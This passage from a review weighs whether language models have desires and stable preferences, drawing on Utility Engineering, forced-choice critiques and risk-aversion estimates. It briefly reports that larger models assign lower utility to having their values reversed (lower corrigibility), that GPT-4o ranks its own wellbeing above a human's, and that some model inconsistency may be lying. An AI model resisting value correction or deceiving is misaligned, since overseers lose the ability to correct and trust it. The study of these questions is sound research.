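Lederman and Mahowald's own argument that language models have attitudes is about names. They begin with the opposing view, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopied sentence has meaning because somebody wrote the original. They argue that even a new sentence from a model can inherit its meaning from human writing, because its words come from human text and training makes the model sensitive to which combinations people can understand.

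Invented names are harder to explain. GPT-4 was asked to pick a historical figure and describe him under a new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference if nobody had used it for him in the training text. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to somebody with it, so if the model had such an intention, that would explain the reference.

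The intention doesn't seem to belong to a person. The people who rate answers don't seem to supply it, because models that never received human feedback can plausibly perform the task too. The writer of the prompt can't be essential, because a random text generator could produce the same prompt by accident. If the reader's understanding were enough, marks left in sand by the wind could refer to Robespierre too. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the example is some evidence for intentions in models. They admit that a defender of bibliotechnism can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

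Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and deny that any output has a literal meaning. Their first premise is that meaning requires intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else assumes she means a cricket bat. They think most people would still judge her statement false, and they conclude that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, because any string of sounds could have had a different meaning. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage compartment of a car. The speaker's intention helps determine which convention she is following.

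Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is that language models lack these intentions. They argue that the models, which developers train on text alone, have no information about the things words refer to and so can't intend to refer to them. They also argue that the way models learn and process information doesn't give them the necessary attitudes. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the models' outputs.

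Both papers connect meaning with intention, but they reason in opposite directions. Lederman and Mahowald start from the impression that a new name refers and infer that there may be an intention behind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the premise that models have no intentions and conclude that the impression is wrong. The connection can't settle which is right, because that depends on whether models have intentions, which is what both sides wanted to find out. The claim about training on text alone is also weaker for models that learn from images too.

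If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's remark that it favours caution is not a statement, so it can't report a preference. But this doesn't show that the model has no preferences. Brokerage software can act on the letter "B" whether or not the letter means anything, and some ranking may still predict which letter appears. A dog can also want a walk without meaning anything by a word. Even if models lack communicative intentions, a further argument that they lack attitudes of every kind is needed to show that they lack desires.

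### Dispositions to act

A dispositional account says that to want something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who desires an outcome is disposed to do what would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. Her beliefs, in turn, dispose her to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if those beliefs were true, so beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. This account is close to interpretationism, but it identifies a desire with the dispositions themselves rather than with the success of an explanation. It is also close to the form of behaviourism in economics that counts what a person would choose as part of her preference.

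On this account, printing "B" after "I choose Option" is weak evidence that the model desires the client to hold portfolio B, because the model may be disposed only to print a letter in that setting. A model with that desire would use different means to the same end in different situations. It would order B if it could, transfer money first if the account were empty, and ask for permission if the order were blocked.

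In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine whether models have such dispositions. They argue that some models can do more than produce text, since they control robots, and that a human who could act only by writing could still have desires. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An older version of ChatGPT offered more after playing the responder. GPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for less as responder after being the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. The results are weak evidence of a goal, because earlier text in a prompt can change later answers for many reasons.

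Coding agents are better evidence. These are language models that software connects to files, editors and other tools. They divide a task into parts, write code, run tests, and change their plan when a test fails. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, it is natural to say that such an agent believes something about the code, wants to satisfy the user's specification and intends to follow its current plan. But they give three reasons for caution:

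- The user sets the agent's goal.
- Each session starts without memory of earlier ones, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up.
- Training, system prompts and user instructions all affect what the agent does, and they may produce a patchwork of competing tendencies with no unified set of goals. Here they draw on Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce only shallow dispositions.

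The origin of the goal seems the least serious of these problems. An accountant may want to finish a client's tax return only because her employer told her to, but she still wants to finish it. The patchwork is more serious for a dispositional account, because it casts doubt on the pattern of using many means to reach one end.

The passage on coding agents is new in the version published in July 2026. In the preprint, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) relied mainly on the games and reached the same tentative conclusion, that the evidence about action was suggestive but not decisive. They also wrote in the preprint's introduction that a model with both internal representations and dispositions to act would have beliefs, desires and intentions. The published introduction omits this claim and presents representations and dispositions as what to investigate. After two years of progress with agents,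 Goldstein and Levinstein have stronger evidence for goal-directed behaviour, but they still call the question open.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour, and some of the inconsistency might be the model lying.

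Either reply would change what a fitted utility function describes. If each conversation is a separate agent, a researcher who asks a thousand portfolio questions in a thousand fresh conversations has one choice from each of a thousand agents. A function fitted to those choices may describe none of the agents, although it could still predict the next agent's answer if they are similar. If the model only wants to please the user, its choices show what it expects the user to like, as they do on Frankish's reading. This second reply also needs independent support, because a researcher could explain away almost any inconsistency as lying.

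Grzankowski and colleagues give a more general defence. They call the argument from instability the robustness strategy, and compare it to the reasoning of a tutor whose student gets good arithmetic results but does no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor may reasonably doubt that the student understands arithmetic. But a failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the ability. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", for example, because they receive the word in chunks and have no direct access to its letters, which can happen even if they can count. Similarly, people who know that the Ark was Noah's often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

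This defence is harder to apply to preferences than to arithmetic. A teacher knows the right answer to a sum and can call a wrong one a lapse. If a model picks portfolio A when A is listed first and B when B is listed first, no external standard shows which pick was the lapse. But the pattern of inconsistencies can help. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, position decided many of the close choices and none of the obvious ones. We would expect this from a chooser with a real ranking and a modest bias, whereas a model that only followed the order of the list would have shown the bias in the obvious choices too.

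Grzankowski and colleagues also examine the etiological strategy, which explains a model's behaviour by its causal history, without appeal to a mind. A sceptic might say that a model talks about its wishes because it has learned from human text full of wishes. They conclude that neither strategy refutes every attribution of mental states, and that both tend to presuppose their conclusions. They recommend treating the everyday practice of attributing beliefs and desires to models as a reason to think models have them, though one that further evidence can defeat, and they advise more caution about consciousness. This seems more reasonable for attributions based on what a model does than for those based on what it says about itself. Training on human text would produce fluent talk of wanting whether or not the model wanted anything, so such talk is weak evidence.

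### States inside the network

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a desire requires an internal state that represents an outcome and drives the system towards it. A model that prefers portfolio B would need something in its activations (the temporary values the network computes while processing a text) that represents the client holding B, or B's return and risk, and that steers the model's actions towards that outcome.

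Goldstein and Levinstein devote most of their paper to whether models represent anything. They collect five conditions for representation from the philosophical literature and argue that models meet each one.

The first condition is that internal states carry information about the world. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7%.

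The second condition is that the states cause behaviour, since a probe might find information that the network never uses. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to represent a square as a different colour, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

The third condition comes from Fodor, who required representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein point to evidence that models learn how parts of the world work. When Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether an improvised object was a mop, its judgements depended more on the object's structure and use than on why someone had made it, much as human judgements do. Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models.

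The fourth condition is that the relations between internal states match those between the things they represent, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that linked the names of reddish colours to numerical colour codes. It could then do the same for blues, which suggests that it had learned from text how colours are related.

The fifth condition is a history of selection. A toad's visual state represents small, dark, moving things because toads with such states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays a similar role, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. They think it makes no difference that changes to the weights, unlike mutations, aren't random.

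Not all the evidence supports the view that language models represent the world. Some researchers have found that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules, and Vafa and colleagues found that models can perform well on a task while their representation of it is only partly coherent. The case for some representation is still strong, but representing something does not imply desiring anything. Othello-GPT represents the board and tends to make legal moves, but this doesn't show that it wants to win. Similarly, a state that represents portfolio B as risky could lead a model to choose B or to avoid it.

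Goldstein and Levinstein are nevertheless more hopeful about settling the question for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a network's internal states. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that this access cannot settle the matter without evidence from behaviour. The Othello experiments support them. Probes found a representation of the board inside the network, but researchers could tell that the network used it only because altering it changed the model's moves. Suppose researchers find a value inside a network that is higher for B than for A, and raising it makes the model answer "B". The value could stand for expected return, for what the user seems to want, or for the letter itself. To find out which, they would have to swap the labels, change the user's instructions and see what the model does with a brokerage account.

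Critics of representationalism often object that people correctly attributed desires to each other long before they knew anything about brains. Lederman and Mahowald add that aliens with a very different internal structure could plausibly have desires too. A representationalist can reply that people also recognised diseases by their symptoms before they knew the causes, and that very different structures can contain states that play the same role. On this view, behaviour is good evidence of a desire, but examining internal states could show that the evidence was misleading.

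### Feeling, need and reward

Some accounts tie wanting to feeling. On a simple version, a commuter wants to take the train if the thought of it pleases her, or if she would be pleased to take it and disappointed to miss it. On this view, a language model has preferences only if it can feel pleasure or something like it. No pattern of portfolio choices shows that it can. Models write about pleasure and disappointment because people do, so their reports of these feelings don't settle the question either.

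The best objection to accounts that tie desire to feeling is that people seem to prefer many things without feeling anything. An investor may prefer a fund with a fee of 0.1% to an identical one with a fee of 0.2% and feel nothing when she ticks the box. A defender can reply that the investor would be annoyed to find she had paid the higher fee, so her preference still depends on what she could feel. But she would be annoyed because she wanted the cheaper fund, so her annoyance seems to result from the preference. Lederman and Mahowald, and Grzankowski and colleagues, separate desire from consciousness, which seems right for predicting choices. Feeling may matter more to whether a frustrated preference harms the model.

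On a need-based account, desires exist because living things have to eat, keep warm and reproduce. Current language models don't meet this condition, for the reasons Frankish gives. A person who wants to finish a crossword is an obvious counterexample to the account, since finishing it doesn't help her survive. A defender can trace her interest to curiosity, which helped her ancestors. This may explain how animals came to have desires, but it doesn't show that desires can't arise in other ways. The chess program in Frankish's own example wants to play without needing anything.

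Learning-based accounts match how developers train language models more closely. On these accounts, wanting something means that one's learning system treats it as a reward, so that getting it strengthens whatever led to it. Much of post-training works this way. People or other AI systems rate a model's responses, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

It doesn't follow that the model wants high ratings, or the portfolios that raters liked. The rating usually comes from outside the network and changes the weights after the response, so training can strengthen a habit of recommending cautious portfolios without giving the network any state that treats caution as a reward. The weights also stay fixed while a client uses the model. One could object that a man who lost the ability to learn would still want his dinner, but a defender of the account can answer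 that his brain still registers the dinner as a reward. For a language model, the question is whether the network itself computes something like a reward for expected outcomes and uses it to change its behaviour, perhaps within a single long task. Researchers could look for such a signal and test what happens when they remove it.

| Account | A model prefers B to A if… | The verdict turns on… |
|---|---|---|
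| Interpretationism | attributing this preference is part of the best usable explanation of its behaviour | whether the attribution predicts new behaviour better than simpler rules do |
| Dispositionalism | it is disposed to bring about B rather than A by whatever means it believes will work | whether it takes different routes to B when wording, tools and obstacles change |
| Representationalism | internal states stand for the outcomes and drive it towards B | whether editing those states changes its choices in the expected way across tasks |
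| Feeling | B pleases it more, or would do so | no agreed observable fact, since neither choices nor reports show feeling |
| Biological need | B serves its needs better | whether it has to maintain or reproduce itself, which current models do not |
| Learning from reward | its learning system treats B as the greater reward | whether the network contains a reward signal for outcomes that changes its later behaviour |

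## Are a model's choices consistent enough for one utility function?

Several of these accounts depend on a pattern that holds across many choices. An interpretationist needs one to make predictions, and a dispositionalist needs the model to favour the same outcome in different situations. The best-known attempt to find such a pattern is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and two American universities. They had 23 language models choose between hundreds of unrelated outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They concluded that the models had developed value systems of their own.

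### Five hundred outcomes

The outcomes are 500 short sentences. In some, the model receives something, such as $10, a kayak or a horse. In others, it does several hours of work, such as helping an author edit a novel. Many describe events in the world, such as poverty falling by 10%, an asteroid devastating the Earth, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. Each prompt presents two outcomes as options A and B, and the model must reply with only "A" or "B" to indicate which implied state of the world it would prefer. The answer has no consequences, so these are hypothetical choices, although Mazeika and colleagues call them stated preferences.

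They asked the model each question ten times with the two options in each order, at temperature 1, and recorded how often it picked each outcome. If a model picks the horse over the kayak nine times out of ten when the horse is option A, and seven times out of ten when it is option B, its probability of choosing the horse is 80%.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about 20 times each, so the researchers fitted the utilities to 8,965 of them. They made a first fit using random pairs, then repeatedly added pairs whose utilities looked close and whose outcomes had not come up often, until they had enough. They tested the utilities on randomly drawn pairs left out of the fit.

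### Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models

The function they fitted is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a fresh draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) every time the question comes up, and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. Each outcome $x$ has a mean utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which measures how much the draws vary. If the draws for two outcomes are independent, the difference between them is also normal, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

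$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Suppose the horse has a mean of 1.0, the kayak has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root is 1, so the model picks the horse with probability $\Phi(0.8)$, or 79%. If the variance of the horse were 3.5 instead, the square root would be 2 and the probability would fall to 66%, although the means are the same.

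With 500 outcomes, the model has 1,000 numbers, which a computer adjusts until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. The assumption that draws are independent is not always plausible. Most choosers would take $10,001 over $10,000 nearly every time, but if the two sums have almost the same mean and their draws vary independently, the formula predicts that they would do so only about half the time.

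The Bradley–Terry model is simpler. It gives each option a single rating $b$ and no variance of its own:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{b_x}}{e^{b_x} + e^{b_y}}$$

This is the softmax rule with two options, so the noise follows a Gumbel distribution rather than a normal one. A probability of 79% corresponds to a rating gap of about 1.31. Chess Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The horse would be about 228 points ahead of the kayak on that scale.

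The data can contradict either model, just as they can contradict Buchanan and Foster's, but the two models' predictions differ slightly. If a language model picks the horse over the kayak 79% of the time and the kayak over a mug 79% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that it will pick the horse over the mug 93% of the time. The Thurstonian model predicts 95% if all three variances are 0.5.

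### What the fitted utilities predicted

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to GPT-4o's choices, and these correctly predicted which outcome it would usually pick in 92.0% of the test pairs. Utilities fitted to a simulated chooser that flipped a coin were right in 50.3%. More capable models' choices were also predicted more accurately, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

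They also estimated how often a model's preferences among three outcomes form a cycle, and found that cycles became rarer as MMLU scores rose. The paper's text reports a rate below 1% for the largest models, but the value it gives for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5%. The rate for the coin-flipper was about 33%.

Utility functions also fit the choices of newer models well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven of them in four narrower domains (religions, animal species, countries and policies). The utilities predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and the lowest accuracy was 88.9%. Even Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, averaged 93.6%, so a model no longer has to be very large to give answers this consistent, at least within a single domain.

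The test of expected utility is more demanding. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to define the gaps between utilities, whereas a Thurstonian fit infers them from how often a chooser picks one outcome over another. The two methods need not agree. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. If the fitted utility of $100 is 0.4 and that of nothing is −0.8, the lottery should have a utility of −0.2. The average difference between a lottery's expected utility and its own fitted utility was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. The trend was similar but weaker for events whose probabilities the model had to judge for itself. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election got roughly the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

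A model could have a large error in this test and still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because its choices between gambles might fit a different utility function that ranks the outcomes in the same order but spaces them differently. The small errors of the better models are still informative, because the fitting procedure doesn't force the two kinds of gap to match.

Other tests looked for signs that the utilities guide behaviour. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest ones named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In models with published weights, Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the network's activations. The probes did little better than chance in the smallest model, but in Llama 3.3 70B they came close to the accuracy of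 the fitted utilities. So the large network contains information about the ranking, though it may not use it when it chooses.

### Exchange rates between lives

The results that attracted most attention concern human lives. Here each outcome combines a number with a group, such as a number of lives in Nigeria or in the United States. For each group $X$, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers $N$:

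$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

Because of the logarithm, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves reach the same height. Suppose both curves have a slope $a$ of 0.5, and the one for Japan lies 1.15 higher than the one for the United States. The number of American lives then has to be $e^{1.15/0.5}$, or about 10, times the number of Japanese lives. They report roughly this rate for GPT-4o, with ten American lives traded for one Japanese life. They also report that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it ranks its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

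The exchange rate depends heavily on the slope. If the slope were 0.25 in the example, the same gap of 1.15 would give a rate of about 100 to 1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore have extreme exchange rates, even if it only mildly favours one country when the numbers are equal. Part of a rate like "ten Americans for one Japanese" may reflect this insensitivity to quantity rather than a considered judgement about the worth of people.

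Mazeika and colleagues write that "value systems have already emerged in AIs" and describe AIs as acquiring their own goals. Their measurements support a narrower claim, that the hypothetical choices of capable models mostly fit one ranking, parts of which are disturbing. Similarly, they describe larger models as less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people change their values. The evidence is that larger models gave lower utilities to descriptions of futures in which their preferences had been reversed. The researchers note that this doesn't show present models actively resisting such changes.

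### Does the method create the coherence?

A model in this experiment has to print a letter for each comparison, and the analysis turns the letters into a ranking. The model can't reply that two outcomes are equally good, or that it has no view. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much this matters when a model compares the lives of people in 11 countries. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of countries in both directions, three times. On a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika's team had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" in 100% of comparisons.

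Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask. They averaged ratings and did not fit logarithmic curves, so they found a hierarchy too but did not reproduce the ten-to-one figure. Models other than GPT-4o also choose neutral answers when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found high rates of neutral answers in many of the 24 models it tested.

But the neutral answers are ambiguous too. GPT-4o may value all lives equally and pick a country only when it has to. Or it may have learned that an assistant should say all lives are equal, while a ranking still affects its answers when that reply isn't available. Mazeika and colleagues hold something like the second view, since they note that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. One could test this by keeping the neutral option and changing the numbers. A model that values all lives equally should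 prefer saving 12 people in one country to saving 10 in another, whichever countries they are. If it still answers "No preference", it is refusing to compare, and we learn little about how it values the lives.

Forced choice can't explain the whole result, though, because requiring a model to answer doesn't make thousands of its answers consistent with each other. The coin-flipper also had to choose every time, and no utility function predicted its choices. The objection is much stronger for pairs that are nearly equal, where a small influence can change the answer, than for a choice between an asteroid impact and a kayak.

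Averaging over the two orders raises a similar problem. If a model always answers "A", it picks each outcome half the time, and the fit treats it as indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is correct, because models use a fixed letter to express indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car. In many models, averaging also made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting choices between new pairs of outcomes.

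This is good evidence that the order effect doesn't destroy the ranking, but weaker evidence that a model choosing by letter is indifferent between the options. An ordinary position bias would produce the same pattern whenever it outweighed the preference. Suppose a model prefers the car to the other option by 0.5 logits, but has a bias of 5 logits towards "A". At temperature 1 it picks the car 99.6% of the time when the car comes first and 1.1% when it comes second, an average of 50.3%. Twenty answers would be too few to distinguish this slight preference from indifference.

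Two studies seem to disagree about how much wording affects a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, rephrased questions and labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and after long passages of code. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions. Khan and colleagues asked five models survey questions about values. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the full answer, often changed the replies by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in different cultural tones. Asking for reasons before the rating substantially changed the results for some cultural dimensions, such as long-term versus short-term orientation.

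These findings are compatible. Mazeika's outcomes range from mugs to global catastrophes, while the letters had the same content and differed only in tone. Suppose the utilities of the 500 outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and each new wording shifts every utility at random by about 0.3. The utilities from two wordings would have a correlation of 0.92, but the two wordings would rank a pair of outcomes whose utilities are only 0.2 apart differently 43% of the time. Utilities can therefore correlate highly over a wide range of outcomes even if choices between outcomes with similar utilities often change with the wording. Reasonable portfolios often have similar utilities.

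A small study of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the effect of format in more recent models. The models chose among twelve options, including writing a poem, designing a water filter, helping with a terrible crime and doing nothing, but did not perform the tasks. They answered either in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice. The study converted their choices into Bradley–Terry ratings, with "do nothing" set to zero. Both models rated the same tasks above and below zero in both formats, but the size of the ratings changed, in some cases by more than chance could easily explain. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks. The forced format hid these refusals and produced a more precise ranking of the harmful tasks.

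The study also offered sequences of two tasks. Ratings of the sequences correlated imperfectly with the sums of the single-task ratings. Haiku 4.5 rated "do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of the same tasks. This can be coherent, because the utility of a sequence doesn't have to be the sum of the utilities of its tasks. A person can happily write one poem and not want to write two. But it makes ratings of single tasks a poor guide to choices between longer jobs.

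### Better versions of the same outcome

*Utility Engineering* tests its fit on new pairs of outcomes that already appeared in other comparisons. The fit has already estimated the horse's utility from those comparisons, so the test only checks whether that estimate also predicts the model's choice between the horse and the mug. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) sets a harder test by changing the outcomes themselves. If a model prefers a new cancer treatment to a new museum, it should also prefer a more effective cancer treatment to the same museum.

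For each outcome taken from Mazeika's list, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions. GPT-5.5 checked that the seven versions, including the original, formed a clear ladder from worse to better, and 100 ladders passed. Each version was then compared with 30 other statements, 20 times per statement, with the order balanced. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, which should never fall as the outcome improves.

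The curves often did fall. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 produced curves that never fell in only 41.3% of cases, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54.1%, and Nano, the smallest, in 25.3%. Letting the models reason before answering raised these figures to 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2%. GPT-5.4 was less coherent than Mini in both conditions, which conflicts with the idea that coherence simply grows with capability.

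These percentages look much worse than Mazeika's 92%, partly because the measure is so strict. A curve has six steps and fails if any of them dips even slightly. If each step went the right way 86% of the time, independently of the others, only about 40% of curves would pass. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge this strictness, but the measure is also lenient in one respect. A flat curve passes, so a model that rejects all seven versions counts as coherent. Still, the steps should be easy, since each version is a clear improvement on the one before. A client would not expect an assistant to become less likely to choose a fund after being told that the fund's fee had fallen.

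### A ranking learned from text

The coin-flipper is a good baseline for ruling out noise, but it can't rule out the possibility that a model answers using what it has learned from text about how much people value things.

Such a model would produce the same kind of coherence. Suppose the network estimates how highly people rate each outcome, with some random error each time, and picks the outcome with the higher estimate. This is Thurstone's model, with the network's average estimates as the means. Cycles would be rare because each outcome has one average score, and rarer still in more capable networks because their estimates are less noisy. The network would also rank many lotteries sensibly, since people write about gambles and a capable model can do the arithmetic. So neither the good fit nor its improvement with scale shows whether the ranking is the model's own.

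Other results in *Utility Engineering* support this explanation. The utilities of different models became more similar as the models became more capable, even across developers, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data is a major reason. When they told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician, its ranking of policies changed with the politician they named. The correlation was 0.98 between the rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between those for Sanders and Donald Trump. So a model can generate a structured ranking for someone it is only imitating.

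They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on questions outside the training set rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. So a ranking that we know came from this training carried over to new pairs.

Models can even pick up a ranking that the people they imitate don't have. In an experiment in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), people had chosen, for example, 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. This shows that they wanted the larger amount, not that they liked the currency. But the models favoured the currency that people had chosen, and GPT-4o always explained the people's choices as a preference for that currency. The tendency weakened as following it became more costly. The models learned this from examples in their prompts and not from pretraining, but it shows how a model can form a preference by imitating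 choices it observes.

The exchange rates are harder to explain this way, because few people write that one Japanese life is worth ten American ones. In the first version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that models may develop utilities that don't purely mirror their training data. The conference version omits this sentence but still describes the value systems as going beyond parroting. However, training text can also produce a strange ranking indirectly. A model's training data may include many appeals for aid to Nigeria and few for aid to the United States, so the model may associate saving lives with the countries where help seems more urgent. If so, the country ranking would change when the prompt specifies that all the people are equally poor and equally hard to save.

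Learning a ranking from other people doesn't stop it from being a preference. Children learn much of what they value from their parents. The important distinction is between knowing what people value and having a ranking that guides one's own choices, and several kinds of data could help to separate the two:

- Researchers could ask a model what most people would choose, and what a good assistant would choose, and compare these predictions with its own picks. The informative pairs are those where they differ. If the model's utilities predict its picks there, in new situations as well, knowledge of other people's values isn't a sufficient explanation.
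- They could train small networks on invented texts in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. This can happen even if every single person is consistent. A network that copies the majority for each pair would reproduce the cycle, while one that forms a single score for each outcome would not.
- They could alter the activations from which probes read an outcome's utility. If this changes the model's own picks and its predictions about other people equally, the network probably has one shared representation of what people value. If it changes only the model's picks, the network has a separate ranking for its own choices.

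The first and third tests may not rule out that a model shares the values it has learned about. For such a model, it is more useful to test whether its ranking of outcomes affects anything besides its answers to questions about that ranking. Zhou and Ackerman offered models highly ranked outcomes as a reward for good writing, but their writing did not improve.

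## Do language models have risk attitudes?

Risk attitudes are easier to study than preferences between things like a kayak and a fall in poverty, where the right ranking is unclear. An experimenter can state a portfolio's return and risk as exact numbers, vary them separately, and work out how much return a model gives up for safety. Buchanan and Foster did this in June 2026 with twelve models from six developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 70B. The models answered each question with a single letter, without extended reasoning.

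### The price of risk

Buchanan and Foster assume that a return of $x$ percent is worth $x - \beta x^2$ to the model. Averaged over all the returns a portfolio might produce, this gives the portfolio a utility of

$$V = \mu - \beta R, \qquad R = \sigma^2 + \mu^2$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $R$ is the average of the squared return. If $\beta$ is zero, only the expected return counts. A positive $\beta$ means risk aversion and a negative one means a taste for risk.

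Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B has 10% and 30%. Then $R$ is 225 + 36 = 261 for A and 900 + 100 = 1,000 for B. B's expected return is 4 points higher and its $R$ is 739 higher, so the two utilities are equal when $\beta$ is 4/739, or about 0.0054. A model should favour B if its $\beta$ is below that value and A if it is above.

How strongly it favours one of them depends on $\kappa$, the scale that turns utility into logits. At temperature 1,

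$$\ln\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \kappa\,(4 - 739\,\beta)$$

Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B has a $\beta$ of 0.0031 and a $\kappa$ of 0.311, so it should pick B about 63% of the time. Mistral AI's Ministral 3 8B has a $\beta$ of 0.0114 and a $\kappa$ of 0.098, so it should pick B about 39% of the time. Google's Gemma 4 31B is more risk-averse than Qwen 3 8B, with a $\beta$ of 0.0045, but its $\kappa$ of 1.48 makes it much more decisive, so it should pick B 74% of the time. Counting risky picks on this menu would therefore make Gemma 4 31B look less risk-averse than Qwen 3 8B.

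A single menu can't separate $\beta$ from $\kappa$, because many pairs of values produce the same odds. Buchanan and Foster therefore chose menus in which return and risk vary as independently as possible. They left out menus in which one portfolio was better on both counts, since these involve no trade-off. For the seven models with published weights, they took the logit gap in 680 menus, corrected it for position bias using the swapped version of each menu, and regressed it on the differences in $\mu$ and $R$. The coefficient on $\mu$ is $\kappa$ and the coefficient on $R$ is $-\kappa\beta$, so $\beta$ is minus the second divided by the first. For the five closed models, they chose the coefficients that made the sampled answers to 400 menus and their swapped versions most likely.

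All twelve values of $\beta$ were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral. Suppose we offer each model a switch from portfolio A, which has an expected return of 6%, to a portfolio with a standard deviation of 30%. According to the formula, Qwen 3 8B would accept if the new portfolio's expected return were at least 8.2%, and Ministral if it were at least 16.3%. The two models could therefore choose very different portfolios for the same client.

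The formula explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in the logit gaps of the models with published weights. The fit depends partly on the menus. When Buchanan and Foster drew menus at random from the same grid, $\beta$ hardly changed, but the share explained fell to between 48% and 71%. $\kappa$ also rose in every model, perhaps because logit gaps stop growing in proportion once two portfolios are very different. The formula also can't hold for all returns. With Ministral's $\beta$, utility peaks at a return of 44% and then falls, which implies that Ministral would turn down an increase from 50% to 60% even with no added risk. $\beta$ is therefore best read as a summary of how a model trades return against risk within this grid. The estimator seems to work within the grid, since Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of $\beta$ and recovered both.

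### Consistent about money, inconsistent about menus

A value of $\beta$ describes a model's choices only if those choices are reasonably consistent. Buchanan and Foster checked this with six tests. One test, completeness, measured the share of probability the model put on the permitted labels.

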